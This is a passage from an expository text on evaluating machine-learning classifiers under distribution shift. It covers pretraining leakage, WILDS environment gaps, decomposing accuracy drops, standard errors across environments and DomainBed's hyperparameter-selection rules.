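Voigt and colleagues also found that duplicates can be hard to recognise. The expressions $x(x+x)$ and $xx+xx$ look different but compute the same function. The main collection kept such variants, so a test program could have an equivalent program in the training set. When they kept only one program per function, the best single-attempt success rate fell from about 30% to about 2%. They attribute the fall to the missing variants, but they had also cut the training set from a million programs to 100,000, which probably explains part of it.

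### Pretraining on the test conditions

Many developers start with a network pretrained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on their own labelled data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this brings the entire pretraining dataset into the experiment. Splitting the developers' own data carefully does not change what the pretraining dataset contains.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined this when the standard starting point was still a network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They compared linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. On a collection of household objects in four visual styles, probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, even though fine-tuning can learn more from the training environments. On another collection,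 probing was slightly ahead on photographs but far behind on sketches, at 45.9% against 77.1%. Probing generally did better where the test images resembled ImageNet, and Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of leakage. This evidence is only suggestive, because fine-tuning can also damage features that were good for reasons other than leakage.

They recommended training from scratch, or starting from a network pretrained on images without labels (self-supervised pretraining), and testing each trained model in several new environments. The choice of starting point changed which training methods looked best. The ranking of ten methods trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking after labelled pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with their rankings after two kinds of self-supervised pretraining. Ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Self-supervised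 pretraining removes only the labels, so the network has still trained on photographs like those in the test.

Training on web data made the problem larger. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, can classify a picture by choosing the label whose text matches best. It did unusually well on sketches and paintings, which many researchers took as evidence that it could handle styles absent from its training data. A 2023 study removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. In 2024, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the cleaned data still contained many other images in the same styles, so the test condition was not unseen. At least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were "renditions", their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures.

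Removing a whole style from the training data requires a classifier that can recognise style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier on 13,000 of them. They set its threshold so high that 98% of the validation images it accepted as natural were natural, but it also rejected more than half of the natural ones. This left 57 million of about 200 million web images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on those images, and again on a set of the same size in which renditions replaced 13 million of them. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

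The model trained without renditions classified 17.8% of the test renditions correctly, while the model trained with them classified 40.8% correctly. Their accuracy on natural images was almost equal, at 39.7% and 39.0%. A third model, trained on 57 million of the web images chosen at random, scored 39.6% on renditions, so the ordinary web mixture already provided most of the benefit. At every training size from 4 to 57 million images, models trained without renditions were about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition test sets as models trained on the ordinary mixture.

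Some ability carried over to the new styles, since 17.8% is far above guessing among hundreds of classes. The figure may still be slightly too high, because up to about three million images in the training set may have been ambiguous or renditions. This estimate comes from a separate set of hand-labelled images, where only 95% of those the filter accepted were natural.

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model in order to test it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, left the pretraining as it was and sorted the test images instead. A CLIP model turns an image $x$ into a vector $u(x)$ and the text "a photo of a", followed by the correct label $y$, into a vector $v(y)$. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between them,

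$$a(x,y)=\frac{\langle u(x),v(y)\rangle}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(y)\rVert},$$

measured before any fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.4, many of which contained the label as written text. They divided the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to climb.

They applied this to five standard collections for domain generalisation, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, holding out one environment at a time for testing. CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state, had the best average of any single method. For comparison, they trained another model on examples from every environment, including the test one.

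| Accuracy (%) | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Poorly aligned camera-trap pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 19.9 |
| Trained on the test environment too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 83.2 |

The first two columns are averages over the five collections. The model that had trained on the test environment also lost 15 points on the poorly aligned images, so those images are harder even without a change of environment. But CLIPood trailed that model by 6 points on well-aligned images and by 19 on poorly aligned ones. Camera traps account for about two thirds of the 19 points. In the other four collections, the gap averaged less than half a point on well-aligned images and about 8 points on poorly aligned ones. Weak pretraining therefore made new environments harder, but how much harder differed greatly between collections.

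Teterwak and colleagues also searched 400 million pretraining images for the closest match to each test image. The similarity of that match predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did, which suggests that pretraining on similar images is not enough if the model learned them badly. But alignment is a poor measure of whether pretraining included similar images. In most collections, alignment was lower for images in which the labelled object was small, such as a car in front of a historic building. CLIP also classifies without fine-tuning by comparing alignment across labels, so it is unsurprising that high alignment goes with correct answers.

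For language models, the equivalent of a near-duplicate is a test question that appears reworded in the training text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched for these semantic duplicates in the training data of models that make it public. Its estimates are probably too low, because the budget did not cover searching the full pretraining text and because developers of newer models often produce rephrasings on purpose. Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models.

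One fix is a live benchmark, which uses only problems published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have trained on those publications, but a new problem may be an old one reworded. Voigt and colleagues object that without access to the training data, nobody can measure how different a new problem is from the old ones.

### If every deployed model has been exposed

A serious objection to this filtering is that a hospital that buys a classifier gets the pretraining with it, so there is little reason to test a version without it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* raises a broader form of this objection, that developers may now be trying to bring every common task into the training data rather than aiming for generalisation to unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues partly accept the objection. They advise using the strongest pretrained network available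 for the best performance, and using less exposed networks only to measure what a training method itself contributes.

The objection holds for conditions that pretraining covered and that will stay the same. A publisher sorting sketches should use the score of about 40%, because its model will also have trained on sketches. The training data must still exclude the test sketches themselves, because the publisher's future sketches will be new to the model.

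The 40% is a misleading forecast for a style of picture that appears after the training data were collected. The 17.8% from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' filtered model is a better guide, although a future style could resemble photographs more or less than sketches do. Similarly, if the pretraining data included slides from the type of scanner that hospital F uses, the score at F is a fair forecast for other hospitals with that scanner, but a much weaker one for a scanner that goes on sale next year. To test performance on new scanners, the developers need slides from a scanner introduced after the pretraining data were collected, or a network trained without slides from one existing type of scanner.

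## How much of the drop in score is due to the new conditions?

A classifier that generalises well can still score lower in a new environment if the cases there are harder. Koh and colleagues point out that wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and that tightly packed wheat heads are harder to detect in a photograph. Even a detector trained in the densest region would have trouble there.

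Labels can also be less reliable in the new environment. Suppose a tumour classifier gives the correct answer for 92% of slides at every hospital, but the pathologists at one hospital mislabel a tenth of their slides at random. The classifier agrees with the recorded label on 92% of the correctly labelled slides and 8% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured accuracy there is 83.6%.

A change in class balance can raise or lower the score. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares validation and test accuracy on eight tasks from SALT, a collection of tabular data. Test accuracy was higher on six of the eight, once by 63 percentage points, even though the input distribution had changed in every task. According to the paper, accuracy can rise like this when the test data favour the most common classes.

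### Retraining on part of the new environment

A classifier's score can drop because the new conditions are unfamiliar or because the test cases are harder. Developers can separate these effects by keeping the test cases fixed and changing the training data. Koh and colleagues describe three main comparisons, each of which subtracts the ordinary classifier's score in the new environment from a reference score obtained with a different combination of training and test data.

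| Comparison | Reference classifier trains on | Reference score comes from | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Seen environments | New cases from the seen environments | The two test sets may differ in difficulty |
| Test-to-test | The new environment | The new environment | A small training set lowers the reference score |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | The new environment | Too few new cases, or a classifier that cannot fit both environments, lowers the reference score |

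The train-to-train comparison gives the environment gap. It takes the least work of the comparisons, because both scores come from one classifier and the developers need labelled cases from the new environment only for testing. It works best when there are many environments and the designer assigns them to training and test at random, since the two groups should then be about equally difficult.

The test-to-test comparison removes differences in difficulty because both classifiers are tested on the same cases. But it is fair only if the reference classifier has as much training data from the new environment as the ordinary one had from the old environments. If a team has 3,000 cases from its old hospitals and 300 from the new one, the reference classifier may do badly just because it had a tenth of the data. The comparison would then understate how much of the drop is due to the new conditions.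 Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for any of the ten WILDS datasets, because most of the data came from the training environments.

The mixed-to-test comparison needs fewer new cases. Suppose a classifier trained on 3,000 cases from several hospitals scores 92% on new cases from those hospitals and 78% at a new hospital. The developers replace 300 of the training cases with 300 from the new hospital and retrain. On the new hospital's remaining cases, the retrained classifier scores 84%, while the original still scores 78%. The 14-point drop then has two parts:

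$$92-78=(84-78)+(92-84)=6+8.$$

Six points of the drop come from the lack of training cases from the new hospital. The two classifiers were trained on the same number of cases and tested on the same cases, so they were meant to differ only in where some of their training cases came from. The other eight points remain even after training on cases from the new hospital, so the developers would attribute them to that hospital's cases being harder to classify.

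Eight points is probably too high an estimate for difficulty, because only a tenth of the retrained classifier's training cases came from the new hospital. If a larger share raised its score to 87%, unfamiliarity would account for nine points and difficulty for five. Two mistakes would make difficulty's share look too small. If the developers added the 300 new cases without removing any old ones, part of the improvement might come from having more data. If some patients appeared in both the 300 cases and the test cases, that would also inflate the retrained classifier's score.

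### The gaps in WILDS

The following results are from Koh and colleagues (2021), who used ERM on standard networks of the time, so the scores are baselines that developers can now beat. They also chose the training settings by performance in new validation environments, which slightly lowered the reference scores and therefore the gaps.

| Dataset | Metric | Comparison | Reference | New conditions | Gap |
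|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from hospitals) | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average over all test reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

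The four gaps are not comparable because both the metric and the comparison change from row to row. On the camera-trap pictures, the metric alone makes a large difference. Macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, fell by 16 points at new cameras, while accuracy fell by only 4, from 75.7% to 71.6%. On the validation cameras, which were also absent from training, macro F1 was higher (37.4) but accuracy was lower (62.7%) than on the test cameras. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to class balance, including differences in how many of each camera's pictures are empty.

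For the tissue images, Koh and colleagues ran a mixed-to-test comparison by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about 12 points of the drop occurred because the classifier had not been trained on images from that hospital. The true figure is probably higher, because one slide shows only a little of a hospital's variation.

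The 93.2% accuracy for familiar hospitals may overestimate accuracy for new patients, because it was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. Koh and colleagues also chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy was 84.9% at the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, but that figure is slightly inflated because they used this hospital to decide when to stop training.

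Unfamiliar staining seems to explain much of the drop. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Tellez and colleagues closed the gap on a variant of this dataset by altering the colours of the training images. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on which two environments are compared.

For the satellite images, the size of the drop depends heavily on the comparison. In a train-to-train comparison, accuracy in the worst region fell by 26.0 points, from 58.3% on images from before 2013 to 32.3% on those from 2016 onwards. When half the training images came from after 2013, with the total number unchanged, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% on the later images. By this measure, about 16 of the 26 points came from not having seen recent images. The retrained classifier was nearly as accurate as the original on the older images, at 59.0%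 against 59.7%, so one classifier could handle both periods.

The worst region also differed between the two periods. Africa had the lowest accuracy on the later images, but on the earlier ones the classifier was right for 69.1% of African images, a higher share than for Asia, Europe or the Americas. Accuracy for Africa alone fell by about 37 points.

Most of the 18.1-point gap for product reviews has causes other than the reviewers being new. The gap is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and both scores come from reviewers absent from training. With only 75 test reviews per reviewer, some would score low by chance even if all were equally easy to classify. Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, which accounts for 6.5 points of the gap. For reviewers who had supplied training data,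 accuracy at the 10th percentile was 57.3%, only 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers.

The train-to-train comparison can also understate the drop due to unfamiliar conditions. In the cell pictures, a classifier has to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. It scored 35.9% in familiar experimental batches and 29.9% in new ones, a gap of 6.0 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced some training pictures with pictures from the new batches, the score in those batches was 39.8%, 9.9 points higher than before. The new batches were apparently easier than the old ones, which made the 6.0-point gap smaller than the drop due to unfamiliarity.

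Some of those 9.9 points may come from near-duplicate pictures rather than familiarity with the batch. The dataset has two pictures from each well, the small compartment in which a group of cells receives its treatment. The retrained classifier learned from one picture of each well in the new batches and was tested on the other.

Choosing the training method with the smaller gap can produce a classifier that is less accurate under both familiar and new conditions. In the source-code dataset, ERM predicted 75.4% of class and method names correctly in familiar code repositories and 67.9% in new ones, a gap of 7.5 points. The training method from *Invariant Risk Minimization* had a gap of only 3.0 points, but it scored 67.3% in familiar repositories and 64.3% in new ones.

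### The datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its new conditions substantially lowered performance. This makes sense for a collection meant to help researchers develop better training methods, since there is little to improve where performance barely falls. But it means that the average gap in WILDS can't be used to estimate how large the gap usually is. An appendix describes several shifts that they examined and rejected, many of which lowered performance only slightly.

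One rejected test used pictures taken from cars, and a classifier had to tell whether each one showed objects such as buses and pedestrians. A classifier trained on pictures from New York was right 87.9% of the time on new pictures from New York and 86.9% of the time on pictures from California. Another, trained on a mixture of daytime and other pictures, scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daytime. Koh and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to reveal a problem, because other researchers had found that models did worse at night when they had to draw an outline or a box around each object.

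Average accuracy on Yelp restaurant and business reviews was 71.5% for new reviewers and 70.9% for familiar ones. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2018, a classifier trained on earlier years was at most 1.1 points less accurate than one trained on reviews from that same period.

A small environment gap can be misleading, as other rejected data show. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, household goods, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, a gap of only 0.2 points. But a classifier trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same test. Clothing reviews were easier to classify, which hid a loss of nearly 8 points from training on other categories. The loss was small or absent for most other categories, but some of the classifiers trained on those categories had far fewer training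 reviews, so their scores may be too low to reveal a loss.

A low score can also be unrelated to unfamiliar conditions. One classifier used records of police stops in New York to predict whether the person stopped was carrying a weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 7.5% of the stops it flagged in the Bronx had turned up a weapon, compared with 22.4% in Manhattan, although the training data covered both boroughs. Training on the same number of stops from the Bronx alone left the figure there almost unchanged, at 7.4%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records may be less informative for some places and groups, in which case better predictions would require recording more about each stop.

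They rejected a genetics dataset because its results were too unstable, but it shows a weakness of using mixed training as the reference. The task was to predict where a protein called JUND binds to DNA in different types of cell. Classifiers trained on several cell types had an average precision of 54.1 on those types and 42.9 on new ones. Classifiers trained and tested on the same single type averaged 62.4. The drop on new cell types was therefore 11.2 points from the mixed classifiers' score on familiar types, but 19.5 points from the single-type classifiers' score. One classifier apparently could not fit all the cell types well, so the mixed score would probably have been too low a reference.

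### Separating changes in the inputs from changes in the labels

Retraining shows how much accuracy a team could regain with data from the new environment, but it does not identify what changed there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop by the type of change, and their method does not require retraining the classifier. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. For an input $x$, let $R_P(x)$ be the classifier's average loss when the label follows the old relation to the input, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss under the new relation. Cai and colleagues then introduce a shared distribution $S$, which contains only inputs that occur in both environments. The increase in loss is

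$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]
={}&\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]}_{\text{harder but familiar inputs}}\\
&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)-R_P(X)]}_{\text{changed relation of label to input}}\\
&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The averages over $S$ cancel when the three parts are added, so the equation holds for any shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mainly use one whose density is

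$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in the old and new environments. This density is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are high.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose the invented hospital example has three kinds of slide, one of which has a stain that the old hospitals never used.

| Kind of slide | Share at old hospitals | Share at new hospital | Share in $S$ | Error at old hospitals | Error at new hospital |
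|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Faint | 40% | 40% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| New stain | 0% | 30% | 0% | not defined | 40% |

Accuracy falls from 92% at the old hospitals to 78% at the new one, so the error rises from 8% to 22%. With equal shares of clear and faint slides, the error is 9.5% under the old relation and 13% under the new one. Of the 14-point drop in accuracy, 1.5 points therefore come from harder but familiar slides, 3.5 from the changed relation, and 9 from rare or unseen slides.

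These parts measure something different from the 6 and 8 points in the mixed-to-test comparison. Suppose retraining halves the error on slides with the new stain, from 40% to 20%, and changes nothing else. The overall error then falls by 6 points, to 16%, which gives the accuracy of 84% in the earlier example. The 9 points for rare or unseen slides therefore include some due to unfamiliarity and some that remain after retraining. Similarly, random labelling mistakes at the new hospital would count as a changed relation, although training there could not remove the errors they cause.

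With real data, nobody knows the densities $p$ and $q$. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to tell whether an input came from the old or the new environment. Its output, adjusted for the sizes of the two datasets, estimates $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is the weight for each old case. In the example, the weights are one third for clear slides and one half for faint ones, which gives the two kinds equal total weight. Each new case gets the weight $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is zero for slides with the new stain. The weighted average losses on the old and new cases are the two averages over $S$. The method needs labelled cases from the new environment, but fewer than it would take to train a new classifier.

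Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data by constructing shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a classifier on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, but left out people's level of education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between input and label, because people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the data and retraining in West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, which shows that whether this relation changes depends on what the input includes.

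In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or younger. The method attributed most of the drop in score on the general population to rare or unseen inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young people, more of the drop came from harder but familiar inputs. Giving the older people more weight then raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

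The method depends on overlap between the two environments. If every slide from the new hospital has a colour that never occurred at the old ones, there are no shared inputs on which to compare $R_P$ and $R_Q$. If only a few slides could plausibly have come from either place, the estimate depends on those few. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when the supports differ, the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and labels is ill-defined and cannot be estimated from data. It proposes a replacement measure and estimators for finite samples.

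For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared a network's internal features instead of pixels. They did this for ERM and for DANN, which trains the network to produce similar features for old and new images. For ERM, changes in the distribution of features accounted for most of the drop. DANN reduced that part but greatly increased the part due to changes in the relation between features and labels, and its overall accuracy on the new images was no better. How the drop divides therefore depends on the features used, and making two environments look alike can move the drop from one part to the other without reducing it.

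### Which change dominates in tabular data?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the decomposition to census and traffic data. In most settings of their benchmark, WhyShift, they trained a classifier on data from one state or city and tested it on data from another. They found 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In most of these pairs, the main cause was a change in how the label relates to the input.

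The paper is inconsistent about how many pairs had a drop in score mainly because of a changed relation. It gives 80% in one place, but elsewhere reports that the change caused more than half the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

For example, a classifier trained in California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. A change in the relation between the input variables and income accounted for 89% of the drop. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well each person spoke English, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. As in the West Virginia example, much of the apparent change in the relation came from a variable missing from the data.

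Shifts over time and in age gave different results. For a classifier of public health insurance coverage trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2017, a changed relation accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point drop. Liu and colleagues also constructed a shift within California from mostly younger people to mostly older ones, and the method attributed none of the 11.2-point drop to a changed relation.

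The 169 pairs, like the datasets in WILDS, were selected for their large drops. They show which change dominates when a tabular classifier loses a lot of accuracy, but not how often such losses occur. Liu and colleagues found that on five tests often used to compare demographic groups, a classifier trained on the largest group made only slightly more errors on the smallest group than the best classifier trained for that group. Most of the 169 pairs compare places, so what they show may not apply to other kinds of environment.

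Liu and colleagues expect the relation between input and label to change less often for images and text, where the input, such as a photograph of a coyote, usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label. A table of income data omits many local economic conditions. The satellite result for ERM fits this expectation, although it comes from only one dataset and depended on the features used. Medical images may be more like tables if the diagnosis also depends on information missing from the image.

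Later studies have used these ideas on other tabular data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the same decomposition to TabPFN v2, a pretrained model for tables. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* describes a change in the inputs as dominant in four of the eight SALT tasks and finds changes in both inputs and relation in the other four. This is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding, because the paper classifies the tasks by how far the distributions moved and by the total change in accuracy, not by how much each kind of change lowered accuracy. A large change in an input that the classifier barely uses may not lower accuracy at all.

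When the relation has changed, developers also need to know which variables are involved. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) introduces SGShift, a method that looks for a small set of variables that can explain the difference in performance between two environments. In the paper's experiments on artificial and real tabular data, SGShift identified the changed variables much more accurately than the other methods tested, and it needed few cases from the new environment.

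## How many environments does a reliable estimate need, and which may be used for tuning?

Retraining and decomposition can explain why a classifier lost accuracy at one new hospital, but the next hospital to buy it needs a forecast of how accurate it will be there, before anyone has tested it on site. The precision of that forecast depends mainly on how many environments the developers tested, and much less on how many examples they collected.

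### Counting environments instead of examples

Slides from one hospital share its scanners, staining and patients, so a classifier tends to do better or worse on all of them than on slides from elsewhere. The unit of sampling is therefore the environment, which here is the hospital.

Suppose the developers test a classifier on $n$ examples from each of $K$ environments. Its true accuracy varies between environments with standard deviation $\tau$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, right or wrong, within an environment. If the environments are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error of the average accuracy is

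$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}.$$

At an accuracy of 0.80, $\sigma^2$ is about $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. With five environments, 1,000 examples from each and a $\tau$ of 0.08,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0064}{5}+\frac{0.16}{5000}}\approx0.036,$$

or 3.6 percentage points. Someone who treats all 5,000 examples as independent leaves out the first term and gets 0.6 points. The true precision is about what 122 examples would give if each came from a different hospital.

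Collecting ten times as many slides from the same five hospitals would lower the standard error only from 3.62 to 3.58 points. Spreading the original 5,000 slides over 50 hospitals would lower it to 1.3. With 1,000 slides from each hospital, a standard error of 2 points requires 17 hospitals, and 1 point requires 66.

These figures assume that the developers know $\tau$. Usually they have to estimate it from the same five scores, and the 95% confidence interval then runs from about 70% to 90%. That interval is for the average over all hospitals. The difference between accuracy at a single new hospital and the estimated average would have a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, and testing more hospitals could not bring this below 8.

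The formula also assumes that the hospitals are sampled at random. If only well-equipped hospitals share their slides, testing more of them does not remove the bias. If the classifier will be used only at the five hospitals tested, 0.6 points is the right standard error, because the estimate does not need to generalise to other hospitals.

A $\tau$ of 0.08 is not unusually large. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested ERM on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, holding out each collection in turn. Accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 97.6%, averaging 77.4%. The standard deviation between collections is about 15 points, so the formula gives a standard error of about 7. The 0.3 they report measures how much the average changed when they repeated the whole study with new random choices. It is useful for comparing training methods on these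 four collections, but not for predicting accuracy on a fifth.

### Why leave-one-environment-out scores are not independent

Leave-one-environment-out testing produces one score per environment, but the formula is only approximate for these scores because it assumes they are independent. With five hospitals, any two classifiers share three of their four training hospitals. Each hospital is also used for testing once and for training four times. If pathologists at hospital B mislabelled many slides, the test score for B will fall, and the other four scores may fall too because those classifiers learned from B's labels.

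Let $r$ be the average correlation between pairs of scores. The variance of the average score is then $1+(K-1)r$ times the value from the formula. With five hospitals and an $r$ of 0.2, the standard error rises from 3.6 to 4.9 points. We cannot determine $r$ from the scores, because an influence that lowers all five equally leaves the spread between them unchanged. The correlation can also be negative, since an unusual hospital may get a low score when held out but raise the other hospitals' scores by adding useful variety to their training data.

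Developers with dozens of environments can avoid this overlap by training one classifier and testing it on a group of environments set aside at the start. Koh and colleagues do this with camera traps. Their tissue dataset has only one test hospital, so $K$ is 1 and the test scores cannot show how much hospitals differ. The only hint is that accuracy was about 15 points higher at the validation hospital.

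### The average, the worst environment or the full list

An average over environments suits a classifier that will run in many places, if its users care about the total number of errors. Giving each environment equal weight prevents the one with the most examples from dominating the average. Koh and colleagues average their wheat results over photographic sessions because some sessions contain many more images than others.

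The worst score matters more when good results in one place do not make up for bad results in another, as with patients at different hospitals. But it also depends on how many environments the designer tested. If a classifier's accuracies across environments follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest of five will be about 71% on average, and the lowest of 50 about 62%, although the classifier is the same. When there are thousands of small environments, such as individual product reviewers, a low percentile is more stable than the minimum.

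With ten environments or fewer, a paper has room to report every score, and an average alone can mislead. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested classifiers that diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound. They held out each of four operating conditions in turn, and ERM scored 42.3%, 83.9%, 76.3% and 77.2%. The average, 69.9%, is more than six points from every score. Classifiers trained on data from the test condition scored over 99% in every case, so the condition where ERM scored 42.3% was not intrinsically difficult.

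### Three rules for tuning

Before testing a classifier, developers have to choose the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of training steps or the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. Normally they pick the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data from the same distribution as the test data, but in domain generalisation they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that tuning is a learning problem too, and so requires an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments. They therefore consider a training method incomplete unless its designers specify how to tune it.

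Their software, DomainBed, compares training methods under equal conditions and includes three selection rules.

1. Validation data from the training environments. The developers set aside a fifth of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions.

2. A held-out training environment. For each combination of settings, the developers run leave-one-environment-out on the training environments alone and average the scores. They then retrain on all the training environments with the best settings. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from one larger population of environments. It is expensive. With five training hospitals and 20 combinations of settings, it takes 100 training runs and a final retraining, while the first rule takes 20 runs.

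3. The test environment itself. The developers choose the settings with the highest accuracy on validation examples from the test environment. Researchers call this oracle selection, because it uses information that would not be available in practice.

The first release of DomainBed compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in unseen environments, in per cent.

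| Selection rule | ERM | Best of the eight other methods | ERM on Colored MNIST alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| A held-out training environment | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 |
| The test environment | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 |

No specialised method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed for four of the datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's improvement to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve the older methods just as much. Much of the reported progress over ERM could therefore have come from unequal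 conditions, though a specialised method might still work.

The low average under the second rule comes mostly from Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits. Without it, ERM's averages under the three rules are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Colored MNIST has three environments, so holding out one for testing and another for tuning leaves only one for training, which is probably too little for the second rule to work well.

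### Why tuning on the test environment measures something else

A score under the third rule shows whether at least one of the 20 combinations of settings works well in the test environment, but not whether developers without data from that environment would have chosen it. On Colored MNIST, the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization* scored 70.2% under the third rule, against 58.5% for ERM. Under the first rule, it scored 51.8%, against 52.0%. Developers would need labelled examples from the test environment to get the advantage of nearly 12 points.

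Choosing the best of many settings also raises the score by luck. Suppose 20 combinations of settings have the same average accuracy across hospitals, but each one's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combination that does best at hospital F will then score about 3.7 points higher there than its average at other hospitals. Tuning and scoring on different slides from F, as DomainBed does with its images, does not solve this problem, because the chosen settings still suit F in particular.

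Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to compare methods, because with unlimited access to the test environment, one could train on its data. They therefore allow each method only 20 looks at the validation score and forbid using it to decide when to stop training. These limits can also make the third rule's scores too low. The rule is still useful for estimating how much accuracy could improve with better tuning. For ERM on the camera-trap pictures in DomainBed, accuracy was 47.2% under the first rule and 52.7% under the third.

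### Seen or unseen environments for validation?

In the DomainBed results, the first rule generally did better than the second, which suggests tuning on familiar environments. Koh and colleagues, who reserve unseen environments for validation, compared the two approaches for ERM on six WILDS datasets and found that tuning on unseen environments was never worse. Compared with tuning on familiar environments, it raised accuracy on tissue from a new hospital from 65.8% to 70.3%, macro F1 on camera traps from 29.8 to 31.0, and worst-region accuracy on satellite images from 31.9% to 32.8%. The two approaches did equally well on the other three datasets.

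This is modest evidence for using unseen environments for validation. The largest difference, 4.5 points, is less than twice its standard error if both figures are averages over ten training runs, the number Koh and colleagues generally use for this dataset. They suggest that their results may disagree with DomainBed's because most WILDS datasets have many more environments, while DomainBed has a few that differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. If the only validation environment is cartoons, settings that suit it may not suit photographs. The exact procedures also differed.

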